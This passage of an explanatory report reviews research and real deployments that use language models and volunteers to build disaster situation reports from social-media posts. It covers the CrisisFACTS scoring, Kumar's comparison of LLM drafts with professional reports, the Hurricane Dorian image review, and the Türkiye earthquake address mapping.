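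Of the facts that the assessors matched to the material they checked, 66% appeared in tweets and 54% in news articles. About a third appeared only in tweets, which is a good reason to include posts in a situation report. The comparison somewhat favours Twitter, though, because the assessors had used tweets to compile the lists of facts.

For the second competition, the organisers dropped the lists written in advance. Assessors instead read the systems' combined output and marked facts as useful, redundant, poor or out of date. Buntain, Horne and colleagues (2023), in *CrisisFACTS 2023*, gave a useful fact 1 point, a redundant one 0.5 and the rest 0, and calculated two scores:

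- comprehensiveness = points for the facts a system returned / number of facts that earned any points
- redundancy = points for the facts a system returned / number of facts it returned

Despite its name, the redundancy score works like precision, so higher is better. Suppose 100 facts earned points on one day. A system returns 32 facts, of which 15 are useful and 4 redundant, so it earns 17 points. Its comprehensiveness is 17/100, or 0.17, and its redundancy score is 17/32, or 0.53. The best entry, which used GPT-3.5, averaged 0.175 and 0.536 over ten disasters. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports a comprehensiveness of 0.160 for a system that used the open model LLaMA, about twice the competition's average of 0.078.

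These scores partly reflect the rules. The organisers took only each system's 32 top-ranked facts per day, so even a perfect system would have scored 0.32 in the example. Buntain and colleagues also suspect that their software failed to merge facts that systems had worded differently, which would lower every system's score.

The models are also old. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) reports better results from a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on one busy day from each of five CrisisFACTS disasters. After the model wrote its first drafts, the researchers used a program that turns the posts and articles into a network of linked facts and repairs claims in the draft that the network doesn't support. This raised precision from 0.65 to 0.96, but recall only from 0.60 to 0.65. Five selected days are too few to compare with the competition results, but the pattern makes sense because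 checking a draft against its sources is better suited to removing unsupported claims than to finding missing ones.

CrisisFACTS measures how well a system summarises the material it receives. In the second competition, systems lost no points for a fact that none of them returned. A system could therefore score very well while leaving out most of what an emergency manager needs to know, if nobody had posted it.

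A newer competition, part of the First Workshop on Language Technologies for Crisis Preparedness and Response (LT4CPR) scheduled for November 2026, is for generating full situation reports. According to LT4CPR's *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026), teams receive social-media messages about a crisis and use the organisers' template to report on impacts, damage, needs and response activities. LT4CPR's *Shared Task*, an earlier announcement, notes that people commonly compile these reports by hand within the first 24 hours of a crisis and update them daily. The organisers say they aim to automate part of that work.

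LT4CPR's guidelines called for comparing sections of each report with a reference report by text similarity, by matching individual bullet points and by whether the confidence labels agreed. However, Kumar (2026) points out in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* that the official results rank systems only by the average of two text-similarity scores. Kumar's study suggests that such a ranking may not favour the most complete reports.

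### Comparing drafts with professional reports

Kumar compared 261 machine-written reports with 121 reports from professional organisations such as the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), UNICEF and the Red Cross federation. The reports covered Cyclone Idai in 2019, hurricanes Irma and Maria in 2017, the 2017 Puebla earthquake in Mexico and the 2018 Kerala floods. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports from English tweets in the HumAID collection, using up to 400 for each day. Each model used two sets of instructions, one general and one listing the topics a report should cover.

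The list of topics came from 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai. An LLM noted what kinds of information each report contained, a program grouped similar notes, and Kumar reviewed the 25 most common groups and approved a final checklist of 15 items:

- **About the report:** its date and other details of issue, and the sources of its information
- **Effects on people:** casualties and people affected, displacement, and health and nutrition
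- **Damage and access:** physical and economic damage, and obstacles to reaching people
- **Aid by sector:** food, shelter, education, and water and sanitation
- **The response:** needs and gaps, actions taken, coordination, and funding

Another LLM judged whether each item was present (1 point), partly present (0.5) or absent (0). The score is a simple average:

completeness = total points / number of items with a readable judgment

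A report with ten items present, three partly present and two absent earns 11.5 points out of 15, or 0.77. If the judge's answer on one of the absent items is unreadable, that item is excluded and the score rises to 11.5 out of 14, or 0.82. The score depends on whether a report covers a topic, so a report with the wrong number of deaths can still earn full credit for casualties.

On Cyclone Idai, Gemini 3.7 Flash, acting as the judge, gave the best group of machine drafts an average score of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. These drafts came from the stronger DeepSeek model with the list of topics in its instructions. The difference was negligible (p = 0.85), and three other judges scored the professional reports higher. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the professional reports 0.845 and the best machine drafts 0.819.

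The comparison also underrates the professional reports. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and 30 of the 56 reports on Idai were longer. When Gemini read 12 long reports from the three main disasters in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the drafts' lead on Idai. Three of the professional documents on Idai were brief snapshots not meant to cover every topic, and leaving those out alone puts the professionals ahead, at 0.834.

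Still, the machine drafts came close. Professional reports don't cover everything either, and those on Irma and Maria averaged only 0.71 to 0.76. An LLM can give an agency a draft with the usual headings and something relevant under most of them. It is also cheap: all the model calls in Kumar's study, including the judging, cost $31.35.

### Why most official figures were missing

Kumar then used a program to extract every number from the drafts and from the same day's professional reports and posts, and to find exact matches. The table gives the results for Idai, Irma and Maria. Kumar treats Puebla and Kerala as supplementary because each had only eight pairs of reports to compare.

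| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that also appear in the machine draft | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that also appear in the draft | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Official figures with a match in the day's posts | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Figures in the draft with a match in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

The models appear to have invented few numbers, since most of the figures in the drafts came from the posts (last row). The drafts were missing so much because at least four-fifths of the official figures had no match anywhere in the day's posts (third row). Even a much better model could not have extracted those figures.

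This is unsurprising, because someone on a flooded street can report that the water has reached the stairs but won't know how many people are in shelters across the province or how much of a funding appeal donors have paid. Deaths are an exception because news outlets report them and people repeat the reports, which may be why the drafts on Irma contained half of the official casualty figures.

Exact matching makes mistakes, so Kumar checked a sample by hand. Of 50 official figures that the program had marked as absent from the posts, 5 did appear in them. Of 25 that it had matched to a post, only 4 were real matches. In the rest, the same number referred to something else, as when "12" is the number of deaths in a report but the number of trucks in a tweet. Matches between drafts and posts were much more reliable, with 24 of 25 correct.

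Applying the first two error rates to the table suggests that about 11% of official figures were in the posts in some form. The samples are small, so the share could be anywhere from 4% to 25%, but most of the figures were missing either way. The table's first row probably includes coincidental matches too. Kumar did not check those matches by hand, so the drafts may have contained even fewer of the official figures.

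It is less clear how far the finding applies beyond these tweets. HumAID is only a small sample of the tweets about these disasters, and the ones left out, especially those from agencies' own accounts, may have included more official figures. In Kerala, where the collection had the most tweets, 39% of official figures had an exact match, although many of these matches may be coincidences. Posts in other languages might also have added figures, particularly for Idai, which hit Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese. But even if the model had found a figure in a tweet quoting an official, that figure would be second-hand, so a careful author would go to the original source.

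The study has other limits. Kumar worked alone, approved the checklist and made the human judgments used to test the LLM judges. Gemini agreed with 91 of those 100 judgments, but all 100 were about Idai, and an independent emergency manager might have agreed less often. The checklist mostly reflects how OCHA reports on a cyclone and leaves out some subjects, such as the protection of vulnerable people. All the drafts came from one family of models, which also helped create the checklist. These problems weaken the comparison of topics covered but matter less for the figures, because matching the figures required neither the checklist nor an LLM judge.

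The drafts also fell short on publication details, such as the date, the report number and the organisation responsible. Professional reports scored higher on these for all five disasters and with every judge, by 0.20 to 0.46 points out of 1. Other gaps varied between disasters. With Luna as the judge, the drafts scored much lower than the professional reports on displacement for Idai, but slightly higher for Irma. An agency that tests a system on one past hurricane could therefore miss a weakness that appears in the next.

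### Why text-similarity scores mislead

Researchers often score a summary by how closely it resembles one that a person wrote. ROUGE-L, a common measure, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Suppose an official report states: "Thirty people died in the eastern district." Here are two invented drafts:

| Draft | Words in the same order | ROUGE-L |
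|---|---|---|
| Three people died in the eastern district. | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| The flood killed 30 in the east. | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |

The draft with the wrong death toll scores three times as high as the correct one. BERTScore reduces the problem of different wording by using a language model to compare the meanings of words in context, and would treat "killed" and "died" as similar. But "three" and "thirty" are also closely related, so it may barely penalise the error that matters most.

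Kumar tested whether these measures could at least identify the more complete drafts. ROUGE-L scores were not significantly related to completeness for any of the three main disasters. Drafts that covered more of the checklist tended to get lower BERTScores, with a rank correlation of −0.43 to −0.47 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Length explains part of this, because longer drafts covered more topics but resembled the reference reports less. For Idai, the correlation weakened to −0.25 after Kumar adjusted for length.

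Asking an LLM to rate a report's overall quality from 1 to 10 was no more useful. Drafts with higher ratings tended to be more complete for Idai but less complete for Irma and Maria, and none of these relationships was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

BERTScore did better in the second CrisisFACTS competition, where it ranked systems in much the same order as the human assessors did, with a correlation of about 0.6 on a similar scale. One likely reason is that the competition's systems ranged from simple search programs to GPT-4, while Kumar's drafts came from two closely related models. Text similarity may be good enough to separate a poor system from a decent one, but not to choose between two decent drafts. The studies also measured different things, as the CrisisFACTS assessors looked for individual facts and Kumar's judges looked for topics.

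Kumar recommends a more direct test for an agency choosing a system. The agency would run the system on a past emergency and count how many figures in the draft match official reports from the same day. It would also compare the draft's coverage with that of professional reports of the same type, since even those don't get a perfect score.

### Scoring how plausible a claim is

A draft would be easier to check if each claim came with an estimate of how far to trust it. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* describes a way to make these estimates for earthquakes. The method uses PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that estimates, soon after an earthquake, how strongly the ground shook in each area, how many people felt it, and the likely deaths and losses.

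The researchers gave a small open model, Gemma 2, each tweet together with the PAGER estimates for the place it came from. The model rated the plausibility of the tweet's claim from 1 to 5 and gave a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. For example, "every house on our street is down" might get a 5 where shaking was violent and a 2 where it was light. The researchers ran the model three times on each tweet and averaged the results.

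They then divided the tweets into four groups by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and had the model write a report from each group. An analyst could start with the claims rated plausible with high confidence and send people to verify those rated plausible with low confidence.

The researchers describe their data as more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes, although the numbers they list for each earthquake add up to only about 28,700. They did not check whether the claims were true. They measured how much the ratings varied, using entropy:

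H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of tweets with each rating. Entropy is 0 if every tweet gets the same rating and 2.32 if the tweets are spread evenly over all five. The plausibility ratings had an entropy of 0.89 to 1.82, so the model did distinguish between tweets. But random ratings would have scored close to 2.32, so a high entropy is no evidence that the ratings are right. The researchers also found that the reports from the four groups differed from one another, by varying amounts. Again, this doesn't establish that one group was more accurate than another.

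The confidence ratings are probably the less useful half of the method, because a large share were at or near 100, as often happens when LLMs rate their own certainty.

Plausibility ratings can also cast doubt on important posts. In March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok, although the rest of the city had little structural damage. The researchers point out that their method might have rated the first posts about the collapse as implausible, since regional estimates would not have predicted it. Responders most needed to see those posts because they reported something the estimates had missed. A low rating is therefore a reason to send someone to check, rather than to leave the post out of the report.

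To test the ratings, researchers would need to compare them with damage surveys made after the earthquake. If surveys confirmed 90% of the claims rated 5 and 20% of those rated 2, an author could rely on the ratings to decide what to check first. Floods and fires would need another source of impact estimates, which may not always exist. The researchers themselves leave human analysts to interpret the claims, check them and decide what to tell others.

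### What the author has to supply

Suppose an LLM writes, from posts about the invented flood, "About 300 people are stranded in the eastern districts, and two shelters are open." An author has to deal with several problems before anyone uses this line to allocate boats.

The number 300 may come from one resident's guess that others repeated. The author needs to replace it with a count from the civil protection agency or the local team, or label it as an unconfirmed estimate from social media. The line also needs a time. If the posts about the shelters date from the morning, a shelter may have filled up or flooded since, so the author has to check before adding "as of 18:00". Each claim also needs a source that a reader can contact or look up.

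The author also has to remove personal data. Kumar found in a spot check that drafts can repeat phone numbers and email addresses from posts. A woman who posts her number so that rescuers can reach her grandmother has not agreed to share it with the dozens of organisations that receive the report. Deleting the number could cut off the only way to reach the family, so the author should first pass it to the rescue team.

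Checking could take longer than drafting. If a report contains 40 figures and each takes three minutes to trace, one person needs two hours. Kumar did not test whether authors who start from a draft finish sooner than those who start from a blank page. A draft could slow them down if most of its figures need replacing. It could also lead them to overlook a subject because the heading already has some text under it.

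Giving the model better sources would reduce this work. Kumar suggests connecting it to the channels that supply official figures and using posts to identify new needs and places to check, but did not test this. The system that Decostanzi and colleagues built partly takes this approach, since about 40% of the collection its documents came from was material from ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. But it depends on reports that people have already written, so it can't replace the people who write the first ones.

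Finally, a report needs an organisation to issue it. A program could easily add today's date, a report number and an agency's logo, which would raise the draft's score on Kumar's checklist. But readers take an agency's name to mean that someone there has approved the contents and will answer for them. Kumar therefore advises against circulating a draft under an agency's name and recommends treating it as an unverified signal. Whoever signs off the report needs to know which figures the author has confirmed and which still come only from posts.

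## What happened when people and machines worked real emergencies together?

In the best-documented cases, volunteers corrected thousands of machine errors during the emergency, but nobody measured whether their work got help to anyone sooner. Their jobs varied widely. After Hurricane Dorian they checked a program's labels, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they trained a classifier. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, staff and volunteers of the Watch Duty app vetted the information themselves.

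### Checking pictures from Hurricane Dorian

Hurricane Dorian struck the Bahamas on 1 September 2019 and North Carolina on 6 September. In *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images by Combining Human and Machine* (2020), Imran, Qazi and colleagues describe a 13-day deployment of an image-sorting version of AIDR. They had tried the platform after the Pakistan earthquake. For the deployment, they worked with the Community Emergency Response Team of Montgomery County, Maryland, whose trained volunteers normally search Twitter by hand and save useful pictures one at a time.

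The system collected 6.9 million tweets and downloaded 279,819 images. Removing copies and near-copies left 119,767. A filter then discarded junk such as cartoons, advertisements and celebrity photographs, which left 77,580. A neural network labelled 11,044 of these as severe damage, 15,342 as mild damage and the rest as no damage.

Every couple of hours, the researchers drew a sample of recent images for the volunteers. It usually included every image the machine had labelled as showing severe or mild damage, and some it had labelled as undamaged. The screen highlighted the machine's label, and a volunteer either kept it or chose another. Over 42 hours, 28 volunteers reviewed 29,136 images, an average of about 1,040 each. They could not judge 1,086 of the images, and the table shows their decisions on the rest.

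| Machine's label | Volunteer saw damage | Volunteer saw no damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | 823 | 721 | 53% |
| Mild damage | 1,265 | 5,233 | 19% |
| No damage | 712 | 19,296 | 4% |

The machine and the volunteers agreed 76% of the time on whether an image showed damage, and 74% of the time on how severe the damage was. Imran and colleagues call these scores reasonable, but accuracy is a poor measure here because nine-tenths of the images showed no damage. A program that labelled every image "no damage" would have scored 90% without finding any damage.

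Precision and recall for the damage images alone are more useful than averages across both categories. Only 26% of the images that the system flagged as damage showed any. The published precision is higher, at 0.89, apparently because it averages the two categories in proportion to their size, and the system was nearly always right when it labelled an image as undamaged. Recall for damage images was 75% in the sample. That figure leaves out any damage images that the junk filter had wrongly discarded, because the volunteers saw only images that had passed it.

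The system missed many aerial pictures and flood scenes, especially floods in low light or fog. It also missed damage partly hidden behind people or a door, trees bending in strong wind, and collages. Imran and colleagues trace many of these misses to training data with too few pictures of floods and wind.

The system's false alarms included piles of rubbish, loose planks, rough seas, memes and groups of people. Most of the 5,233 undamaged images that it labelled as mild damage were maps of the hurricane's path, so volunteers spent part of the emergency rejecting more than 2,600 maps one by one. The researchers planned to use these corrections to train the system for later disasters, so rejecting maps did not stop it from flagging more during this one. Retraining the network during the event, as AIDR did with text, might have spared volunteers much of this work.

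The volunteers rejected about three-quarters of the machine's damage labels, so they probably didn't simply accept its judgements. They may still have missed damage in images it had labelled as undamaged. Only one volunteer judged each image, and the team's leader rechecked about 2,000 images, or 7%.

The volunteers reviewed more images in 42 hours than the 26,386 that the system flagged in the whole deployment, yet they left more than 17,000 flagged images unreviewed. If they had looked only at flagged images, they could have covered all of them with the same effort, but nobody would have found the 712 pictures of damage that the system missed. A team in a hurry could start with the flagged images labelled severe, since more than half of them showed damage.

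Review also started late for the Bahamas. Relief organisations usually make a rapid damage assessment within 48 to 72 hours, but the volunteers began on the evening of 6 September, five days after the storm arrived there. The team usually ends by reporting to an agency such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Imran and colleagues don't report which of the Dorian images reached officials, or any decision that changed because of them.

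### Teaching a classifier during COVID-19

*Human-AI Teaming for COVID-19 Response* (Hughes, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) describes a much longer project, which ran for six months from March 2020 and covered Washington, D.C., and its surroundings. It involved ten researchers, three emergency practitioners and 120 volunteers. The volunteers came from eight Community Emergency Response Teams, several non-profit groups and the researchers' universities.

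The practitioners supplied keywords, and a system called CitizenHelper used them to collect tweets from the region. Volunteers marked whether each tweet was relevant to the pandemic, whether it described preventive or risky behaviour, and whether its tone was positive or negative. The team had chosen these categories after talking to local emergency managers. The team then trained one classifier to find relevant tweets and another to sort them by behaviour.

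The relevance classifier had a lower F1 than the behaviour classifier (0.73 against 0.81) but a higher AUC (0.88 against 0.77). One possible reason is that F1 depends on how common a category is. If 70% of test tweets belong to a category, a program that flags every tweet gets an F1 of 0.82. The behaviour classifier may therefore have been worse at telling tweets apart. It also received only the tweets that the relevance classifier had labelled relevant, so a report of a crowded indoor party would have gone no further if it had been labelled irrelevant.

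During the summer of 2020 the researchers held 61 hour-long interviews by video call. Volunteers shared their screens and explained their choices aloud as they labelled. Each person in the first round gave three interviews, so that round covered at most 20 people. In the second round, volunteers relabelled tweets that the trained classifier had already coded.

The second round resembled the experiments in which people saw the machine's answer first, except that the reviewers were volunteers working on a real emergency. Hughes and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers changed the classifier's labels, or any results from a comparison group that labelled the same tweets without seeing those labels. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how volunteers worked than of how accurate they were.

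The engineers used the interviews to improve the system while the project was running. Several volunteers were shocked by how much profanity they had to read, so the engineers replaced common swear words with a neutral marker that kept the rest of the tweet readable. They also fixed the navigation on the labelling screen after volunteers struggled with it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a flood lasting two days would leave little time for such changes.

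Local volunteers also brought knowledge that the software lacked. Keri Stephens, one of the lead researchers, said in Route Fifty's *Human-AI teaming for DC-based emergency response* that the volunteers could recognise landmarks and the abbreviations people use on Twitter. Such knowledge matters most for posts like the one about the grandmother upstairs. The team did not compare local volunteers with people from elsewhere on the same tweets, so it is unknown how much this knowledge improved accuracy.

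Officials heard about the work, but it's less clear that they used it. For eight weeks from late March 2020, the lead practitioner, Steve Peterson, reported on it at FEMA meetings of volunteer and non-profit groups. Most of those briefings took place before the summer interviews. FEMA then ended the meetings before the team could present its lessons to local planning committees in one of the agency's regions. Hughes and colleagues write that the project let practitioners reduce risk, but they don't name a decision that it influenced. In 2021 Peterson told Route Fifty that agencies "will not commit to more than a briefing" on the tool, although local and federal officials had liked the research.

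### Finding addresses after the earthquakes in Türkiye

Two earthquakes struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 53,000 people in the country. People trapped in collapsed buildings, or their relatives, posted addresses on social media. Rescuers needed to know the exact building, which was harder to identify than whether a post was a call for help.

Within hours of the earthquakes, Turkish programmers had gathered on Discord, a chat service, to build afetharita.com, whose name means "disaster map". Their group, the Open Software Network, had more than 21,000 volunteers by 10 February, according to *Turkey-Syria earthquakes* (Elci, 2023).

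*Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, a first-hand account published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes how the system worked. Many calls for help circulated as screenshots of text messages, so one program first extracted the text from each one. A version of BERT trained on Turkish then picked out the name, telephone number and address. Another service converted the address into coordinates, and the site plotted them on the map.

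Volunteers supplied calls for help and the addresses they had extracted from them by hand, and the machine-learning team trained its first address model on these examples. To sort posts by need, such as food or shelter, the team began with models that required no labels. It later organised a labelling effort and trained its own classifier, and the training took about three minutes on one graphics card. The team prioritised recall for this classifier because it considered missing a call for help worse than raising a false alarm.

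Anyone could also review the address model by entering a tweet and marking the model's answer as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The team used these judgments to test later versions. Hugging Face describes no step in which a person approved each address before it appeared on the map, so rescuers may have been the first to check many of them. Gündoğmuş recalls in *How an Open-Source Disaster Map Helped Thousands of Earthquake Survivors* that the site later added information verified by reliable sources and let users filter for it.

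*Tweets Under the Rubble* (2023) presents a separate tool that was better at finding calls for help (an F1 of up to 98.30 out of 100) than at extracting the details in them (up to 84.32). A rescue team may need several details to be right at once. If an address consists of a district, a neighbourhood, a street and a building number, and the software has an 84% chance of getting each one right, it would get the whole address right about half the time, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster in badly written posts, which would make the result somewhat better.

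For *Verifying reports of collapsed buildings from twitter aftermaths of earthquakes*, Şeker (2023) collected 46,011 tweets about rubble in Hatay, the province with the most damage, from the first 24 hours. A search for address-like patterns narrowed these to 20,249. He found no automatic method that could reliably extract the addresses or turn them into coordinates, so he had to do this by hand. Some posts named a building without a street, and one gave only "kışlasaray 1 hatay", a neighbourhood and a number.

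He therefore took the 100 most widely shared reports, looked up each address on online maps, and checked the locations against drone photographs. He could locate 53 buildings exactly, and 46 of these had collapsed. For the vaguer addresses, he looked for destruction within 100 metres and found it in all but three cases. He puts the overall accuracy at about 90%.

The 87% for exactly located buildings is the more useful figure because, in a city with so many ruins, a circle 200 metres across will often contain a collapsed building even if the report is wrong. The reports also weren't typical, since thousands of people had shared some of them, and drone photographs can't show whether anyone was alive inside. Still, most of the widely shared reports pointed to real destruction, and the harder problem was often finding the building.

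According to Gündoğmuş, the disaster map went live about 30 hours after the first earthquake. That is fast for a new system, but Şeker cites earlier research that found most rescues after earthquakes happen within the first 24 hours. On 8 February the government temporarily blocked Twitter, which disrupted the software collecting posts.

The map had 627,000 visitors in ten days, and the group shared its data with aid organisations. Gündoğmuş repeats a colleague's announcement that the map helped the rescue group AKUT save 160 people, but does not say how anyone arrived at that number. Furkan Kılıç, one of the map's main developers, told Elci, "We don't know how many lives were saved with this map." Even a confirmed list of rescues would not show how many people the map saved, because some of the teams might have reached the same buildings through neighbours or emergency calls.

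### Counting needs by district

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) wanted to use the posts to find where needs were greatest, which requires less precision than sending a team to one building. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qatar Computing Research Institute processed more than 94 million tweets for UNDP within a month. About two million mentioned a province or district. The researchers looked for requests for help, mentions of missing people, and offers of or requests for shelter, then mapped the results by district.

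They used 500 tweets that people had labelled to test three ways of finding these posts. One was a keyword search. The other two used Mistral-NeMo, an LLM, with either detailed or short instructions, and neither included examples. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Type of post | Keyword search | LLM, detailed instructions | LLM, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General help requests | 0.49 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
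| Missing people | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.99 |
| Shelter requests or offers | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.40 |

The LLM did much better than the keyword search overall, but it missed about half of the help requests with short instructions and found only 23% of them with detailed ones. On HumAID, however, the wording of the instructions had made almost no difference, so an operator should probably test the wording on each new event. The test used only 500 tweets, so the scores for the rarer categories are uncertain.

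Finding half of the requests may be enough to rank districts by need if the system misses a similar share in each district. Operators would need labelled samples from several districts to check whether it does. Finding individual families requires much higher recall.

It isn't certain what responders received at the time. Mistral-NeMo came out in 2024, so its results must date from after the earthquake. Qatar Computing Research Institute's *Türkiye Earthquake (Twitter data)* (2023) shows that the institute had shared files on help requests, shelter, missing people and damage with humanitarian organisations by 28 February 2023. If the text files came from a keyword search like the one in the test, they would have missed at least three-quarters of the posts in every category. Al-Emadi and colleagues write that the maps helped UNDP and others assess needs faster, but don't measure the time saved.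 They also advise checking information from posts against other sources.

### Analysts attached to a control room

In Germany, some volunteers work directly for decision-makers. The Federal Agency for Technical Relief, a government body that assists in disasters, set up a Virtual Operations Support Team in 2016. The team now has more than 60 members, all volunteers, according to the German Committee for Disaster Reduction's *Social Media in Civil Protection and Disaster Management*. They specialise in analysing social media and other public sources and in making maps.

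During the floods of July 2021, 22 of these analysts worked remotely as part of the emergency operations centre in Wuppertal, using software to monitor eight social-media platforms. According to DKKV's summary, the team sorted what it found into 23 categories and prioritised posts about threats to public health and safety.

Unlike the volunteers in Libya, the analysts in this arrangement have a link to the people making decisions. Analysts attached to a control room can learn which bridge or neighbourhood an incident commander is worried about and search for information about it. They can also find out that a report is no longer useful and move on.

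A survey afterwards found that the team's information had broadened the control room's picture of the situation and helped it communicate with the public. This comes closer to measuring an effect than most of the other cases. But recipients' opinions of the information are weaker evidence than a record of decisions, and the survey can't separate the value of the analysts from the value of their software. DKKV's summary also calls for further research on how to include such analysts in urgent decisions, so making the team part of the control room had not fully solved this problem.

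### What Watch Duty automates

Watch Duty is a non-profit app that tells the public about wildfires in the United States. More than 2.5 million people used it during the week of the Los Angeles fires in January 2025. About two dozen staff and more than 100 volunteers gathered, vetted and published the information (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions, expands to help*).

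Unlike the volunteers who checked images after Dorian, these volunteers listened to emergency radio traffic and followed aircraft reports and announcements from local agencies. The app's roughly 300 current volunteer reporters also use cameras, satellites and material from users. Much of this information comes from people who are fighting the fire or managing the response, so it needs less sorting than a stream of tweets. John Mills founded the app in 2021 partly because rumours and unrelated posts on social media could bury urgent updates.

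Watch Duty automatically delivers the reporters' work to users through maps, text updates and phone alerts, and it also automates some of the collection of information. In June 2026 it added floods, using warnings, river levels and other data from federal agencies. Users can ask for an alert when a particular river gauge reaches a chosen height. A program can do this by comparing two numbers, without interpreting any language. Aoun Angueira describes no AI that sorts posts or writes updates, and presents the vetting as the reporters' work.

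Watch Duty's team of fewer than 150 could serve 2.5 million people because its workload, like that of CrisisTracker's curators, depended mainly on the number of events. The team might find it harder to serve that many people if it tried to answer each user's call for help.

Some evidence suggests that people acted on the information. Matt Blea, who lived in Altadena, told Aoun Angueira that the app influenced him to leave earlier. His home later burned down. His account makes it plausible that the app helped others too, but nobody has compared users' evacuation times with those of similar people who relied on official alerts.

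Watch Duty's reporters also have an advantage over local officials, who must manage the incident while informing the public. "Our only responsibility is to watch and listen," said Pete Curran, a retired firefighter who works as a meteorologist for the app. This division of work may explain some of the app's speed, and a control room could copy it by assigning a few people solely to incoming reports.

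### Workload and keeping volunteers

So many people turned up to help in Türkiye that managing them became work in itself. Gündoğmuş describes people crowding into the same voice channels, wanting to help but not knowing how, whereas estimates of how many reviewers a system needs usually assume that people will turn up and know what to do. The organisers restricted some channels, split the teams by skill and appointed people to reject badly prepared proposals. Later they recruited product managers to decide which tasks developers should start. A standing team could make most of these arrangements before a disaster.

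The volunteers also worked to exhaustion. Gündoğmuş reports working 33 of the first 37 hours and recalls colleagues who had not slept or were close to passing out. Hugging Face describes dozens of people building the models without sleep. Tired people are presumably more likely to mislabel a post or deploy a faulty program, though neither account includes data on errors over time. Shifts would be safer but require a second team ready to take over.

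Much of the burden was emotional. Gündoğmuş found the images of destruction and the tension on social media harder to handle than the programming. One member of the team learned that searchers had found a relative's body. The German committee also lists distressing pictures and videos among the risks of using social media in disasters. Local volunteers are useful because they know the area, but they may also be the most exposed because they often have friends and family there.

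Longer projects need volunteers to return. The Washington volunteers had carried out 12 COVID-19 missions by spring 2021. Route Fifty reports that 89 people had taken part the year before, and that Peterson expected about 20 to join the next stage, on vaccine hesitancy. That stage was a different task and may have needed fewer people, so the drop doesn't reliably show how many lost interest. But a team that planned for 89 reviewers and got 20 would have to narrow what it reviewed.

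Students supplied much of the labour, but Hughes and colleagues report that they left so often that training never stopped. The project did its most intensive work in the summer, when students had no classes, and a hurricane during examinations would have been harder to staff.

To keep volunteers involved, the researchers and Peterson made short videos thanking them and explaining what their labels had contributed. Staff were available during interviews and training to reset passwords and solve technical problems. When the project ended, Peterson sent participants coins with the response team's emblem, a custom in American emergency services. The project did not test whether these measures made anyone stay longer, though they seem sensible and cost little.

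Watch Duty, by contrast, grew from more than 100 volunteers during the Los Angeles fires to about 300 by June 2026. It has paid staff, received nearly $6 million in grants and donations in 2025, and covers emergencies that recur every year. Volunteers can also see the public using their work. Any of these, or the publicity from the fires, could explain the growth. An agency that wants reviewers for its next disaster would probably do better to keep a small, permanent group that practises between events than to appeal for volunteers on the day.

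### Comparing a response with and without people

None of these deployments had a comparison group in which the same system worked without people. In the Dorian deployment, volunteers removed 5,954 false alarms and found 712 pictures the system had missed, but these corrections may have had no effect on the response. The figures don't show whether officials would have acted on the false alarms, already knew about the missed damage, or received the corrections in time.

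Most accounts of these deployments come from people who built or joined the systems. They were in the best position to describe the work, and they report many of its problems openly. But a team whose map nobody used has less reason to publish, so successful deployments are probably over-represented.

When there are too few reviewers to check every post, researchers could fairly make the missing comparison between reviewed and unreviewed posts. During Dorian, more than 17,000 flagged images went unreviewed. The team could have chosen at random which flagged images to review first, then passed both reviewed and unreviewed images to officials, clearly labelled. Researchers could have recorded how long officials took to act on each kind and how often a site visit confirmed the damage. The team would still have reviewed as many images as it had time for. Calls for help would need more care, because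 reviewing the most urgent ones first could save lives, but a team could still choose at random among calls of similar urgency.

A tool from Texas A&M University might suit such a trial. It uses an LLM to label each post by type of event, whether it is informative, and what kind of humanitarian information it contains. The researchers used posts from past disasters that people had already labelled. As of 6 November 2026, the tool was still under development and no one had used it during an active disaster, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026). The team plans to turn it into a conversational agent that emergency staff can question, and could compare reviewed and unreviewed answers when they first deploy it.

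## What happens when false, missing or invented information gets through?

A false report can send a crew to the wrong place, and a missed call for help can leave someone without it. Uneven posting can leave a whole district off the map, and a false public summary can mislead residents. Human reviewers have the best chance of stopping false summaries, because there are few to read and each check protects everyone who would have seen the summary. A reviewer can also question a doubtful post, but she often can't confirm from a desk whether it is true, and she can't act on a call for help that nobody posted.

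### A rescue call for a house that had not collapsed

An earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. That evening, according to The Japan Times (2024), a 25-year-old company employee in another part of the country began posting calls for help on X. Police believe he made about a dozen posts saying that a collapsed house had trapped his family. He had copied an address in the city of Wajima from a map on his phone. Someone outside the region saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police officers went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured. Police arrested the man that July. He admitted posting the calls and said he had wanted a lot of responses.

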